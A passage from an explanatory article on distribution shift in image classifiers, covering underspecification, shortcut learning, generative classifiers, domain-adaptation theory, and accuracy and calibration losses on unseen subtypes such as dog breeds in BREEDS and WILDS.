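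The copies also disagreed with one another. On ordinary photographs of the objects, two copies disagreed about 24.5% of the time, compared with 51% on ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. Part of that increase is unsurprising, because the copies were right only 26% of the time on ObjectNet and could make different mistakes. The medical results are harder to explain this way. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type not used in training than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and how often a model is right) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

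D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this failure from one in which the wrong rule scores best on the training data. Doctors sometimes draw in ink around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. If those judgements used information that isn't in the photograph, a classifier can get the best possible training score only by using the ink, so every retrained copy will use it. With underspecification, a good rule scores as well as a bad one, so retrained copies may differ. A developer can look for underspecification by training several copies and comparing their answers on unlabelled deployment photographs.

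Later work has mostly accepted underspecification and focused on how to deal with it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between two models that fit equally well. For the two collie-club rules, one labelled photograph of a pointer would be enough. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies a prostate-cancer risk model and uses clinicians' experience as a requirement in addition to fit to the data.

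The problem also affects published comparisons. An earlier analysis estimated that 86% of medical-imaging classification papers had a more than 5% probability of falsely claiming to beat a rival method. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between random seeds to that calculation, which raises the evidence a paper needs. For scientific work that aims to explain as well as predict, *Position* (2026) warns that several defensible ways of preparing a dataset can give equal accuracy but imply different mechanisms. It recommends preferring those whose conclusions stay the same across the alternatives.

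### How feature shift becomes concept shift inside a model

Unlike the collie club's training set, the original has 25 short-haired dogs in a thousand photographs. These are enough to show that the coat rule is imperfect, but the rule still scores 92.5% in training, compared with 50% in deployment.

A model that uses only coat length faces concept shift, even though P(dog | whole photograph) has not changed. In training, 475 of the 525 long-haired animals are dogs, so P(dog | long hair) is about 0.90. In deployment, 50 of the 100 long-haired animals are dogs, so the probability is 0.50. The model would face the same shift if the developer had given it only a measurement of coat length.

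The general formula shows why. Let z be the part of the input that the model uses. Then

P(y|z) = sum over all x that share z of P(y|x) · P(x|z)

Feature shift leaves P(y|x) unchanged but can change P(x|z), the mix of photographs that share a value of z. For example, most photographs of long-haired animals show collies in training, but in deployment half show collies and half show long-haired cats. If all photographs with the same z have the same P(y|x), changing the mix does not change P(y|z), so a model that uses everything relevant to the label is safe. P(y|z) can also stay the same for a model that uses less. The snout rule is equally accurate on all four kinds of animal, so a long muzzle means "dog" with probability 0.90 in both training and deployment.

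Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, call features of the second sort "core" and features like coat length "style". Within each class, the distribution of a core feature stays much the same from place to place, while the distribution of a style feature can change. To show how much harm relying on style can do, they altered photographs of faces so that people with glasses had lower image quality than people without, and trained a network to detect glasses. The network misclassified 2% of test photographs with the same pattern. When they reversed the pattern, it misclassified 65%, which is worse than guessing.

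A model can also use too little because nobody recorded the rest. Suppose a medicine harms 30% of collies and 2% of other dogs, and a clinic records each dog's weight but not its breed. If half of its 25-kilogram patients are collies, the risk at that weight is 16%. At a clinic where a tenth are collies, it is 4.8%. The medicine is the same, and so is its effect on each breed, but a model that receives only weight faces concept shift. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the general case with e for the unrecorded circumstances, or "environment":

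P(y|x) = sum over e of P(y|x, e) · P(e|x)

If the inputs contain no information about e, P(e|x) is the frequency of each environment, and any change in those frequencies changes P(y|x). The clinic would have to start recording breed, because a more flexible model would not help.

### Why training settles on coat length

The dog photographs contain enough information to label every one correctly, and a rule based on the animal's anatomy would score 7.5 percentage points higher in training than the coat rule. Something besides the training score must therefore lead the model to use coat length. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses two relevant terms from earlier work. A feature's predictivity is the fraction of examples in which it matches the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. Coat length has a predictivity of 0.925. It is probably also highly available,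 since fur covers most of the animal, whereas a muzzle is small in the picture and looks different from every angle.

Networks can rely entirely on the most available feature, even when another feature also determines the label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. Every network they trained used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change the answer. Using larger networks or combining several networks did not change this. The 2026 paper reports a method that does get networks to use the vehicle half, by treating the strongest components of what a network has learned as its most important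 features.

Shah and colleagues' networks all had the same blind spot, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) likewise found shortcuts that persisted across random seeds. D'Amour and colleagues found instead that copies of BERT, a language model, differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs, even though they were nearly equally accurate at judging whether two sentences mean similar things. The correlation between a copy's associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Both results are plausible, because every copy learns a cue that is much easier than the others, but which cue a copy learns depends on chance when several are about equally easy. Agreement between retrained copies is therefore weak evidence that they use the right features.

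Geirhos and colleagues trace the preference for shortcuts to four parts of the learning process: the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimiser, which adjusts the network's parameters. The usual optimisers tend to find simple functions first. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) links the early preference to variance. In its test images, handwritten digits in red or green, colour alone accounted for 25% of the variation between images, and networks readily learned to use it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut also becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label gets stronger.

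The loss then does little to make a network learn anything beyond coat length. With cross-entropy, the −log p(y|x) of maximum likelihood, the gradient of each photograph's loss with respect to the model's score has size one minus the probability the model gives the correct label. At the start this is about 0.5 for every photograph. Once the network has learned how coat length relates to the label, it falls to about 0.10 for each long-haired dog and about 0.05 for each short-haired cat, but is above 0.9 for the 75 exceptions in each thousand photographs. A large network can reduce the loss on these exceptions by learning anatomy, but it can also memorise them, and the remaining gradients are then too small to teach it much more.

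Marty and colleagues offer a different account, which predicts when more data will help. They treat learning as compression. The best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the labels, counting the description of the model itself:

total cost = bits to describe the model + N × (excess bits per label)

N is the number of training examples. In the example of dogs and cats, knowing only coat length leaves about 0.38 bits of uncertainty per label, while knowing the full anatomy leaves none. If the coat rule takes 100 bits to describe and the anatomy rule takes 10,000, the coat rule needs fewer bits in total until N reaches 9,900 / 0.38, or about 26,000 photographs. If 99% of dogs and only 1% of cats had long hair, the coat rule would leave just 0.08 bits per label, and N would have to reach about 120,000.

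In this theory, more data can favour the worse rule. If the reliable features leave some labels uncertain, a large enough dataset makes it worthwhile to learn complicated clues about where each example came from, and those clues can fail in a new place. This could happen with blurred photographs of dogs but not with clear ones, where anatomy determines every label. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with small watermarks, and as the amount of data increased, the features that networks used changed in the order the theory predicts. The theory assumes that networks behave like ideal compressors, and nobody can measure the description lengths for a real photograph classifier, so the figure of 26,000 only illustrates the trade-off.

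### Testing the account with generative classifiers

If the loss is partly responsible, a different loss should reduce the problem. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that a network trained to generate its data has to model every variation in them, though they doubted that this alone would give good results on new distributions. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested the generative approach in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. An ordinary (discriminative) classifier learns P(y|x) directly. A generative classifier learns P(x|y), what each class looks like, and then picks the label with the largest P(x|y) · P(y). It cannot rely on coat length alone, because a model of what dogs look like also has to account for the muzzle and ears.

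For images they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph as a dog or a cat, the program adds noise to it, then removes the noise once given the label "dog" and once given the label "cat". It picks the label with the smaller error. For text they used a small language model that receives the label first and then predicts the words.

Li and colleagues compared these classifiers with ordinary training and three methods designed to counter shortcuts. They trained every model from scratch and chose settings by accuracy on familiar data, without using any information about the shortcut. The "hard" columns below give accuracy on the worst-scoring group, on a new source, or both:

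| Benchmark and task | Ordinary training, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Ordinary training, hard data | Generative, hard data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: water bird or land bird | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon: tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW: satellite images, later years and worst region | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
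| CivilComments: toxic comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the best score on hard data in all five cases, but its lead over the next-best method varied a lot. On Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut, the best of the other methods reached only 32.9%. On CelebA, one of them reached 68.9%, half a point behind the generative classifier. That method normally relies on data balanced to break the shortcut, but here it could balance only the classes. The comparison is therefore fair for developers who don't know what their model's shortcut is, but would be less fair for those who do.

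Two further tests by Li and colleagues bear on the explanation. On CivilComments, they measured how strongly each comment pushed the network to change during training. In the discriminative model, the push from comments that fitted the shortcut soon vanished, while in the generative model it stayed roughly constant and was similar for comments that fitted the shortcut and those that did not. They also kept the same text network and changed only its objective. Learning P(y|x) gave 35.7% on the worst group, adding the task of predicting the text without the label gave 35.4%, and learning P(x|y) gave 61.4%. Modelling text was therefore not enough, and the gain came from modelling the text given its label.

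On the available evidence, model size does not explain the image results either. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million, but larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. The image encoder matters more. The diffusion models worked on images compressed by an encoder that other researchers had trained on extra data. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a simple one fitted to each benchmark alone, the Waterbirds score fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still almost twice the score of the best competing method, and on Camelyon the simple encoder did better than the original.

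On CivilComments, the method lost almost 11 points on familiar data. For a two-class image problem, each answer took 200 passes through the diffusion network, and Li and colleagues say the method currently requires too much computation to be practical.

Generative classifiers also have a bias of their own, because they favour features that are consistent within a class. The researchers examined this with artificial data in which one core feature separated the two classes perfectly, one shortcut matched the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 other features were noise. A simple generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, whereas logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, needed thousands. But when the researchers made the core feature four times as variable within each class, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted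 data. In the dog example, the bias helps if muzzles vary less than coats, but the collie club's coats don't vary at all, so it wouldn't help there.

### What no method can guarantee

Generative classifiers replace one preference with another, and no method can do without a preference. The example from Dive into Deep Learning, in which the labels for dogs and cats are swapped overnight, shows why. A learner with the old labelled photographs and the new unlabelled ones receives the same data whether or not the swap happens. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one of them must be 50% or more.

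That example is concept shift, which feature shift rules out by definition. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that a learner can still fail without concept shift. Suppose the possible inputs are numbered points along a line. The training inputs all fall on odd numbers and are labelled "cat", while the deployment inputs all fall on even numbers. The even points might all be cats or all be dogs, and both possibilities are consistent with feature shift because no even point was labelled in training. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its error rates in the two cases again add up to 100%. The paper proved that for any learning method, some labelling of this kind gives an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half, however many labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs the method receives.

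Photographs are like the odd and even points in that no deployment photograph is identical, pixel for pixel, to a training photograph. The assumption that identical photographs have the same label therefore gives a learner no information about deployment photographs, unless the learner also assumes something about how the labels of similar photographs relate.

Ben-David and colleagues considered two such assumptions, both relative to a given family of models. The first is that the two input distributions are close. To measure this, take any two models in the family, find how often they disagree in training and in deployment, and double the largest difference between those frequencies. Call the result d. The second is that one model does well in both places. Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and deployment error that any model in the family achieves. Earlier work had shown that for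 every model in the family

|deployment error − training error| ≤ λ + d

Learning therefore succeeds when λ and d are both small, but it can fail when only one of them is, even under feature shift. In the example of odd and even points, the inputs are close by this measure, but if the even points are dogs, no model that divides the line at a single point does well on both sets. A second theorem covers the reverse case, in which a good model exists but the inputs are far apart. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that the feature-shift assumption cannot replace either of the other two and is redundant when both hold.

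The coat and snout rules show how loose the bound can be. The snout rule has an error of 10% in both training and deployment, so λ is 0.2. If its mistakes are independent of the coat rule's, the two rules disagree on 16% of training photographs and 50% of deployment photographs, so d is 0.68. The bound therefore allows a model's error to change by 0.88, but the coat rule's error rises by only 0.425 and the snout rule's doesn't change. A developer could estimate d from unlabelled photographs, but estimating λ requires deployment labels.

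These are worst-case results, and Ben-David and colleagues accept that adaptation often works. In practice, the labels of pointers are not chosen to defeat a particular classifier. The theorems show that when a method succeeds, some assumption beyond feature shift was true, and the developer should be able to state that assumption.

### Assumptions that restore hope

One candidate assumption is overlap, which requires every kind of input common in deployment to have a reasonable share of the training data. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) lists a version of this among the assumptions that can make adaptation possible, requiring the ratio of training probability to deployment probability to stay above some positive number. The ratio is 25 to 450, or 1 to 18, for short-haired dogs, and zero at the collie club. A tiny overlap does not help much. Ben-David and colleagues point out that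 their examples would be essentially unchanged if the missing points had a tiny probability in training.

Overlap also has to apply to kinds of photograph, since individual photographs never repeat, and this requires an assumption about similarity, such as the one behind nearest neighbours. Another is the cluster assumption, also on the 2017 list, which holds that inputs with the same label lie close together and few inputs fall in the gaps between classes. A learner can then extend the label "dog" to pointers if they sit at one end of a continuous range of dogs. If pointers form a separate cluster, the assumption implies that they share a label, but not which one.

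In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner proved that even under strong assumptions, the total sample needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of that sample can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are usually much cheaper to collect than labels.

A developer can instead specify which features should not matter. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen do this with groups of photographs, where each group shows the same object under different conditions. For the dog program, the developer could photograph a few poodles before and after clipping. The photographs of each poodle show the same dog and have the same label, so any difference in the model's answers comes from the coat or some other passing condition, and training can penalise that difference. Only a small fraction of the photographs need to come in such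 groups. The method protects only against the kinds of change that the groups contain, so photographs of clipped poodles would not prepare the model for an unfamiliar ear shape.

Labels from deployment reduce the need for such assumptions. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to weight them against a larger set of training labels, depending on how far apart the two distributions are and how many examples come from each. Even a few deployment labels can distinguish between rules that do equally well on the training data. If the collie club's developer labels ten photographs picked at random from deployment, the chance that none of them shows a short-haired dog is about 0.25%, and one such photograph is enough to show that the rule classifying every short-haired animal as a cat is wrong.

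## What happens to accuracy and confidence on unseen breeds and other subtypes

Researchers can reproduce the collie club's problem with real photographs by training a classifier on some breeds of dog and testing it on others. The correct answer is always "dog". Breeds are subtypes, meaning kinds within a class. This is the severe form of feature shift, in which the training data contain none of the subtypes that appear later.

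### Splitting ImageNet by breed

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) ran the best-known tests of this kind in *BREEDS*. They started with ImageNet, whose 1,000 narrow classes include more than a hundred dog breeds, and merged similar classes into broad ones. The original labels then identified each photograph's subtype.

Santurkar and colleagues did the merging with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. WordNet groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", though they look nothing alike, and its branch for dogs is 25 times larger than its branch for cats. The researchers therefore edited the hierarchy heavily by hand so that each group looked coherent and groups at the same level were about equally broad. They then picked a fixed number of subtypes for each broad class and randomly assigned half to training and half to testing.

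One of the resulting benchmarks, Living-17, has 17 kinds of animal, with two subtypes of each for training and two for testing. The training dogs are bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the test dogs are Great Pyrenees and papillons. For domestic cats, the training subtypes are tiger cats and Egyptian cats, and the test subtypes are Persians and Siamese. All the photographs come from one collection, so a change of camera or collecting method is unlikely to explain a drop in accuracy.

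Networks from 2020 usually lost more than 30% accuracy on the unseen subtypes. On Living-17, the image classifier ResNet-50 scored 92.4% on new photographs of the subtypes it had trained on and 58.2% on the unseen ones. Random guessing would score about 6%.

People did much better than networks on unseen subtypes. Santurkar and colleagues showed paid annotators 20 photographs from each of two unnamed groups and asked them to sort new photographs between the two. The annotators' accuracy fell only slightly when the new photographs showed unseen subtypes, and on Living-17 the fall was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network was more accurate than the annotators on familiar subtypes but less accurate on unseen ones. The researchers left the groups unnamed to stop annotators from using what they already knew, but an adult who has seen hundreds of dogs will still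 recognise a papillon as a dog. The result is therefore good evidence that the photographs contain enough information to determine the label, but weaker evidence that people learn better than networks from the same examples.

Santurkar and colleagues also looked at where in the network the failure occurs. Most layers of an image classifier turn the photograph into a list of features, and the last layer combines those features into a score for each class. The researchers retrained only the last layer, using labelled photographs of the new subtypes, and ResNet-50's accuracy on those subtypes rose from 58.2% to 86.0%. Much of the information needed to recognise a papillon was therefore already in the network, but the last layer had learned to weigh it in a way that suited bloodhounds and Pekinese. This fits the account of shortcuts in the previous section, in which useful features are available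 but training relies on others. Networks trained entirely on the new subtypes did better still, so the recovery was only partial. The 86.0% figure is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the learning rate for the retraining by its test accuracy.

Changes to the original training helped much less. Erasing random patches of the photographs or training on images altered to mislead the network raised the share of accuracy that survived the shift by a few percentage points at most. Adding random noise lowered that share, and so did training on pictures with scrambled textures, which was meant to make the network rely more on shape. More recently, the generative classifiers of Li and colleagues were more accurate on unseen subtypes than ordinary networks with the same accuracy on familiar ones. The advantage was much larger on Entity-30, a BREEDS benchmark that mixes animals and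 objects, than on Living-17.

When Santurkar and colleagues chose test subtypes closely related to the training ones, accuracy fell less than with a random split, and it fell more when they chose distantly related ones.

Casteels and Hellinckx (2020), in *Exploiting non-i.i.d. data towards more robust machine learning algorithms*, grouped photographs of 120 dog breeds and 67 cat breeds by appearance. They held out one group of each animal for testing, so the mix of breeds differed from that in training. A simple classifier ranked a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat 78.5% of the time. When they penalised it for relying on cues whose usefulness varied between groups of training photographs, the figure rose to 81.7%. They tried only one split, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

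### Accuracy falls but confidence mostly does not

A classifier assigns a probability to each class, and its confidence is the largest of these probabilities. If the dog program's confidence dropped whenever a photograph showed an unfamiliar breed, the developer could send the low-confidence photographs to a person, and the shift would do little harm.

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested this on five datasets, including Living-17 and its counterpart for man-made things, Nonliving-26. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad categories, with 383 subtypes for training and 3,872 for testing. The classes in iNaturalist-25 are 25 orders of living things, and the subtypes are species, with 3,427 for training and another 3,427 for testing. CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures, served as a rough check.

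They trained five designs of network, from AlexNet, which dates from 2012, to the more modern ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, though only two small designs on CIFAR-100. Every network in the main experiment started from random values, because a network pretrained on ImageNet might already have met the "unseen" breeds. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Accuracy, seen → unseen subtypes | Confidence, seen → unseen | Calibration error, seen → unseen |
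|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% → 60.7% | 93.4% → 82.3% | 2.5 → 21.7 points |
| Living-17 | 89.2% → 56.8% | 93.4% → 84.4% | 4.5 → 27.6 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% → 45.3% | 88.1% → 71.8% | 4.4 → 26.5 points |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2% → 63.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 10.3 → 19.3 points |

On Living-17, accuracy fell by 32 points and confidence by 9. The other model designs behaved similarly, and the newer ones were no more reliable. Calibration error increased most for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-25 and Living-17, and for ConvNeXt-T on Nonliving-26.

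The last column is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which measures how far a model's confidence is from how often it is right. To compute it, Su and colleagues sorted the answers into 15 bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the dog program gives 60 answers with a confidence of about 95% and gets 48 right, then gives 40 answers with a confidence of about 60% and gets 24 right. The first bin is 15 points too confident and the second is exactly right, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. If a model is too confident in every bin, the ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On the unseen Living-17 subtypes, that is 84.4 − 56.8 = 27.6 points.

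The ECE can depend on where the bin edges fall. Su and colleagues repeated the calculation with bins that held equal numbers of answers, and the increases changed by at most 0.7 points. Two measures that need no bins also got worse for every combination of network and dataset.

Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time on the seen Living-17 subtypes, but only 75% of the time on the unseen ones. A developer who sends the least confident answers to a person for review would still catch some mistakes on unfamiliar breeds, but far fewer than tests on familiar breeds would suggest.

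### Blurred photographs and unfamiliar breeds

Su and colleagues tested whether the overconfidence was specific to unseen subtypes or would follow any similar loss of accuracy. They corrupted photographs of the seen subtypes in 15 ways, such as adding blur or noise, at five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption, they estimated the severity at which ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had lost on unseen subtypes, then compared the drops in confidence. They excluded any corruption whose five levels did not span that loss of accuracy.

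On Living-17, corruption lowered confidence by 19.0 points on average, compared with 8.9 for unseen subtypes. Across the four larger datasets, the averages were 17.3 and 9.9. Corruption lowered confidence more than unseen subtypes did on each of the four, though the iNaturalist-25 figure is based on only three kinds of corruption, since most of the others reduced accuracy too much even at the mildest level. Under corruption, as with unseen subtypes, confidence fell less than accuracy, but it fell about twice as far.

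A plausible reason is that blur removes evidence for every class, so no class gets a high score. A sharp photograph of a papillon still contains fur, ears and a face, which the network may match strongly to a class, even if it is the wrong one. The probabilities only compare the available classes, none of which stands for "an animal unlike those in training".

### Why recalibration leaves a gap

Developers often use temperature scaling to correct overconfidence after training. The network's last layer gives each class a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, T, before applying the formula. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing which class has the highest probability. With two classes, a confidence of 95% becomes 88% if T is 1.5 and 76% if T is 2.5.

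The developer chooses T on held-out labelled photographs, which under feature shift show only the seen subtypes. A network is usually only a little overconfident on these, so the best T is modest. Su and colleagues got values between about 1.2 and 1.7. On Living-17, this lowered ResNet-50's calibration error from 4.5 to 2.2 points on seen subtypes, but only from 27.6 to 19.6 points on unseen ones. The best result was on iNaturalist-25, where the error on unseen species fell from 19.3 to 8.3 points, still six times the error on seen species. A more flexible correction called vector scaling left an error of 25.3 points on Living-17's unseen subtypes, possibly because it fitted the seen subtypes too closely.

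The correct T for unseen subtypes was between 2 and 3. Su and colleagues could find it only by using the labels of the test photographs, which a developer would not have. This T reduced the error on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised the error on seen subtypes to about 10, because it made the network's confidence on them too low. It also could not restore the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. For a classifier with two classes, such as the dog program, dividing the scores by T leaves the order of its answers from most to least confident unchanged.

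Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, had already studied calibration on eight datasets, including Living-17 and Entity-30, with slightly more hopeful results, although Su and colleagues describe calibration on unseen subtypes as unexplored. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the set used for choosing T and labelled them with equal probability for every class. Making texture photographs about a tenth of the set was enough to improve calibration under shift on all eight datasets, but it often worsened calibration on familiar photographs, as the larger T did in the 2026 study. They also found that combining two adjustments to the training loss that discourage extreme probabilities halved the calibration error on Living-17 and Entity-30 when no later correction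 was applied.

A developer could use a different T for each kind of photograph if the program could tell which ones showed unfamiliar subtypes. Su and colleagues tried three scores for detecting them, and low confidence worked about as well as any. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of seen-subtype photographs, it caught between 12% and 16% of unseen-subtype photographs on ImageNet-25, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, and 6% on iNaturalist-25. If the collie club's program caught 12% to 16%, it would flag between 54 and 72 of the 450 short-haired dogs in a thousand deployment photographs, along with about 28 of the other 550 animals.

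Scoring each photograph by the distance from its features inside the network to the nearest class average did slightly worse than chance. This is probably because training required the network only to label bloodhounds and Pekinese "dog", not to tell them apart. It would then map them to similar features, and a papillon's features may fall among them.

### Why "dog" stayed reliable

In ImageNet-25, some categories have far more seen subtypes than others, and the averages hide enormous differences between them. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

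| Category | Subtypes in training | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Calibration error on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% → 96.0% | 2.2 points |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% → 91.3% | 3.5 points |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3% → 49.7% | 27.5 points |
| Amphibian | 8 | 92.3% → 82.0% | 9.8 points |
| Cat | 5 | 89.7% → 67.0% | 20.2 points |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% → 5.3% | 80.6 points |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% → 19.3% | 60.0 points |

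The network misclassified nearly every unseen kind of big cat, with an average confidence of about 86%. One possible reason is that "cat" is also one of the 25 categories, so the network could easily choose it by mistake. With dogs, its accuracy fell by less than three points and it stayed well calibrated.

Across the 25 categories, the rank correlation between the number of seen subtypes and overconfidence on unseen ones was −0.82, where −1 would mean that every category with more subtypes was less overconfident. Overconfidence fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seen subtypes, so halving it would take about four times as many. Accuracy on seen subtypes, which is what a developer can normally measure, did not help predict overconfidence once the number of subtypes was taken into account. But the number of subtypes is only a rough guide for any single category,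 since amphibians had fewer subtypes than vegetables and did much better.

Training on a wider variety of breeds should help for two reasons. If every dog in training is a bloodhound or a Pekinese, many features separate those two breeds from the other animals, and some of those features will fail on a papillon. Few features are common to 117 breeds, and those are more likely to hold for a new breed. A new breed is also more likely to resemble at least one of 117 breeds than one of two.

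The correlation alone cannot establish this, because dogs had other advantages. Categories with more subtypes also had more photographs. Dogs made up 117 of the 383 training subtypes, about 30%, so training would have favored "dog" as the answer for uncertain images. That bias would raise the score for dogs on the test set, even though it had equal numbers from each category.

Su and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test on ImageNet-25. They held the number of training photographs per category fixed and varied only how many subtypes those photographs showed:

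| Subtypes per category | Accuracy on seen subtypes | Accuracy on unseen subtypes | Calibration error on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8% | 26.1% | 32.5 points |
| 2 | 85.2% | 35.9% | 32.2 points |
| 3 | 85.6% | 44.4% | 27.8 points |
| 4 | 85.8% | 45.8% | 25.8 points |

With the same number of photographs, going from one subtype to four raised accuracy on unseen subtypes by almost 20 points and reduced the calibration error by about 7 points. This is much better evidence that variety itself helps. The effect of each individual step is less certain, since each row is a single training run, and the calibration error barely changed between one subtype and two. The test also stops at four subtypes, where the network is still wrong more than half the time, so the claim that having 117 breeds protects "dog" still depends on the correlation.

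The iNaturalist-25 results are consistent with this. The dataset has an average of about 137 training species per order, and it had the smallest losses of any dataset in the study. This suggests that a thousand photographs of many breeds would help the dog program more than a thousand photographs of collies, even if none showed the breeds it meets in deployment.

Training on more subtypes does not protect against every kind of shift. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the number of subtypes per class in a first round of training, then trained the networks further to identify animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. With the number of photographs held fixed, the extra subtypes made no difference to how well the networks handled photographs from cameras in new places. Those photographs were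 unfamiliar mostly in their setting, and including more breeds in the training data adds little variety in setting.

### What these networks leave open about large pretrained models

The networks in the 2026 study are small and were trained on at most a few hundred thousand photographs, while developers today usually start from a model pretrained on a far larger collection. In one control, Su and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes and trained a new last layer for the 25 broad categories. The 1,000 classes did not include the unseen subtypes.

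With ImageNet pretraining, accuracy still fell by 28.0 points on unseen subtypes, compared with 30.3 without it. Confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2, so calibration error rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2. The score based on internal features, useless without pretraining, now ranked a photograph of an unseen subtype as more unusual than one of a seen subtype 75% of the time. Pretraining on ImageNet is modest by current standards, so this control shows a partial improvement but not how much pretraining on more data would help.

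Larger pretrained models have done better in calibration tests, though few of those tests involve unseen subtypes. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers built on four such models were consistently better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, and after comparing model sizes they attributed the gain to the pretraining. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that heavily pretrained image models tended to be underconfident on familiar photographs. Shift raised their confidence relative to their accuracy, as it does for other networks, but this partly cancelled the underconfidence, so their calibration error often fell. Temperature scaling chosen on familiar photographs could then make calibration worse, and for one model it added 3.4 points of calibration error under the most severe corruption. The shifts in these tests were corruptions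 and new or difficult photographs of the same 1,000 classes. When the researchers adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions, which look little like the pretraining data, calibration error rose as accuracy fell, as it usually does.

Pretraining did not prevent severe overconfidence on satellite images either. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models pretrained on such images had an average calibration error of 40 points under simulated cloud, and temperature scaling did not change it.

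Accuracy has also improved a lot. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 89.8% accuracy at identifying plant and animal species in the iNaturalist 2021 dataset, using a pretrained model with only a simple classifier trained on its features. The ResNet-50 in the 2026 study scored 76.2% at the much easier task of choosing among 25 orders, even for species it had trained on. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) sorted Living-17 photographs into their 17 classes with 96.0% accuracy, using pretrained features and no labels. Neither the iNaturalist test nor the Living-17 test held out any subtypes, so neither measures what happens on unseen ones.

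Holding subtypes back is difficult when a model has been pretrained on a large share of the photographs on the web. Those photographs almost certainly include papillons, even if the developer leaves that breed out of the final training set. A fair test would need subtypes that are also missing from the pretraining data, such as newly described species or products that did not exist when the data were collected.

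## How much accuracy is lost in real use, and how much of the loss is feature shift

The breed experiments change one thing and keep the rest of the photograph collection the same. Real deployments change many things together: the background, the camera, how common each class is, and sometimes the correct answers. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which a move to new places, times or users causes a large loss. They trained standard models of the period in the ordinary way and scored them on familiar and new sources. These are some of their results, including two from a driving dataset that they left out of the collection because the loss was small:

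| Task | Training data | New data | Score on familiar sources | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in wildlife photos (macro F1) | 243 cameras | 48 other cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Identify animals in wildlife photos (accuracy) | 243 cameras | 48 other cameras | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Find tumours in images of tissue | 3 hospitals | Another hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Complete class and method names in code | Over 5,300 code projects | Other projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |
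| List the kinds of object in a street scene | New York | California | 87.9% | 86.9% |
| List the kinds of object in a street scene | All hours | Outside daytime only | 87.1% | 89.7% |

### Wildlife cameras and tissue slides

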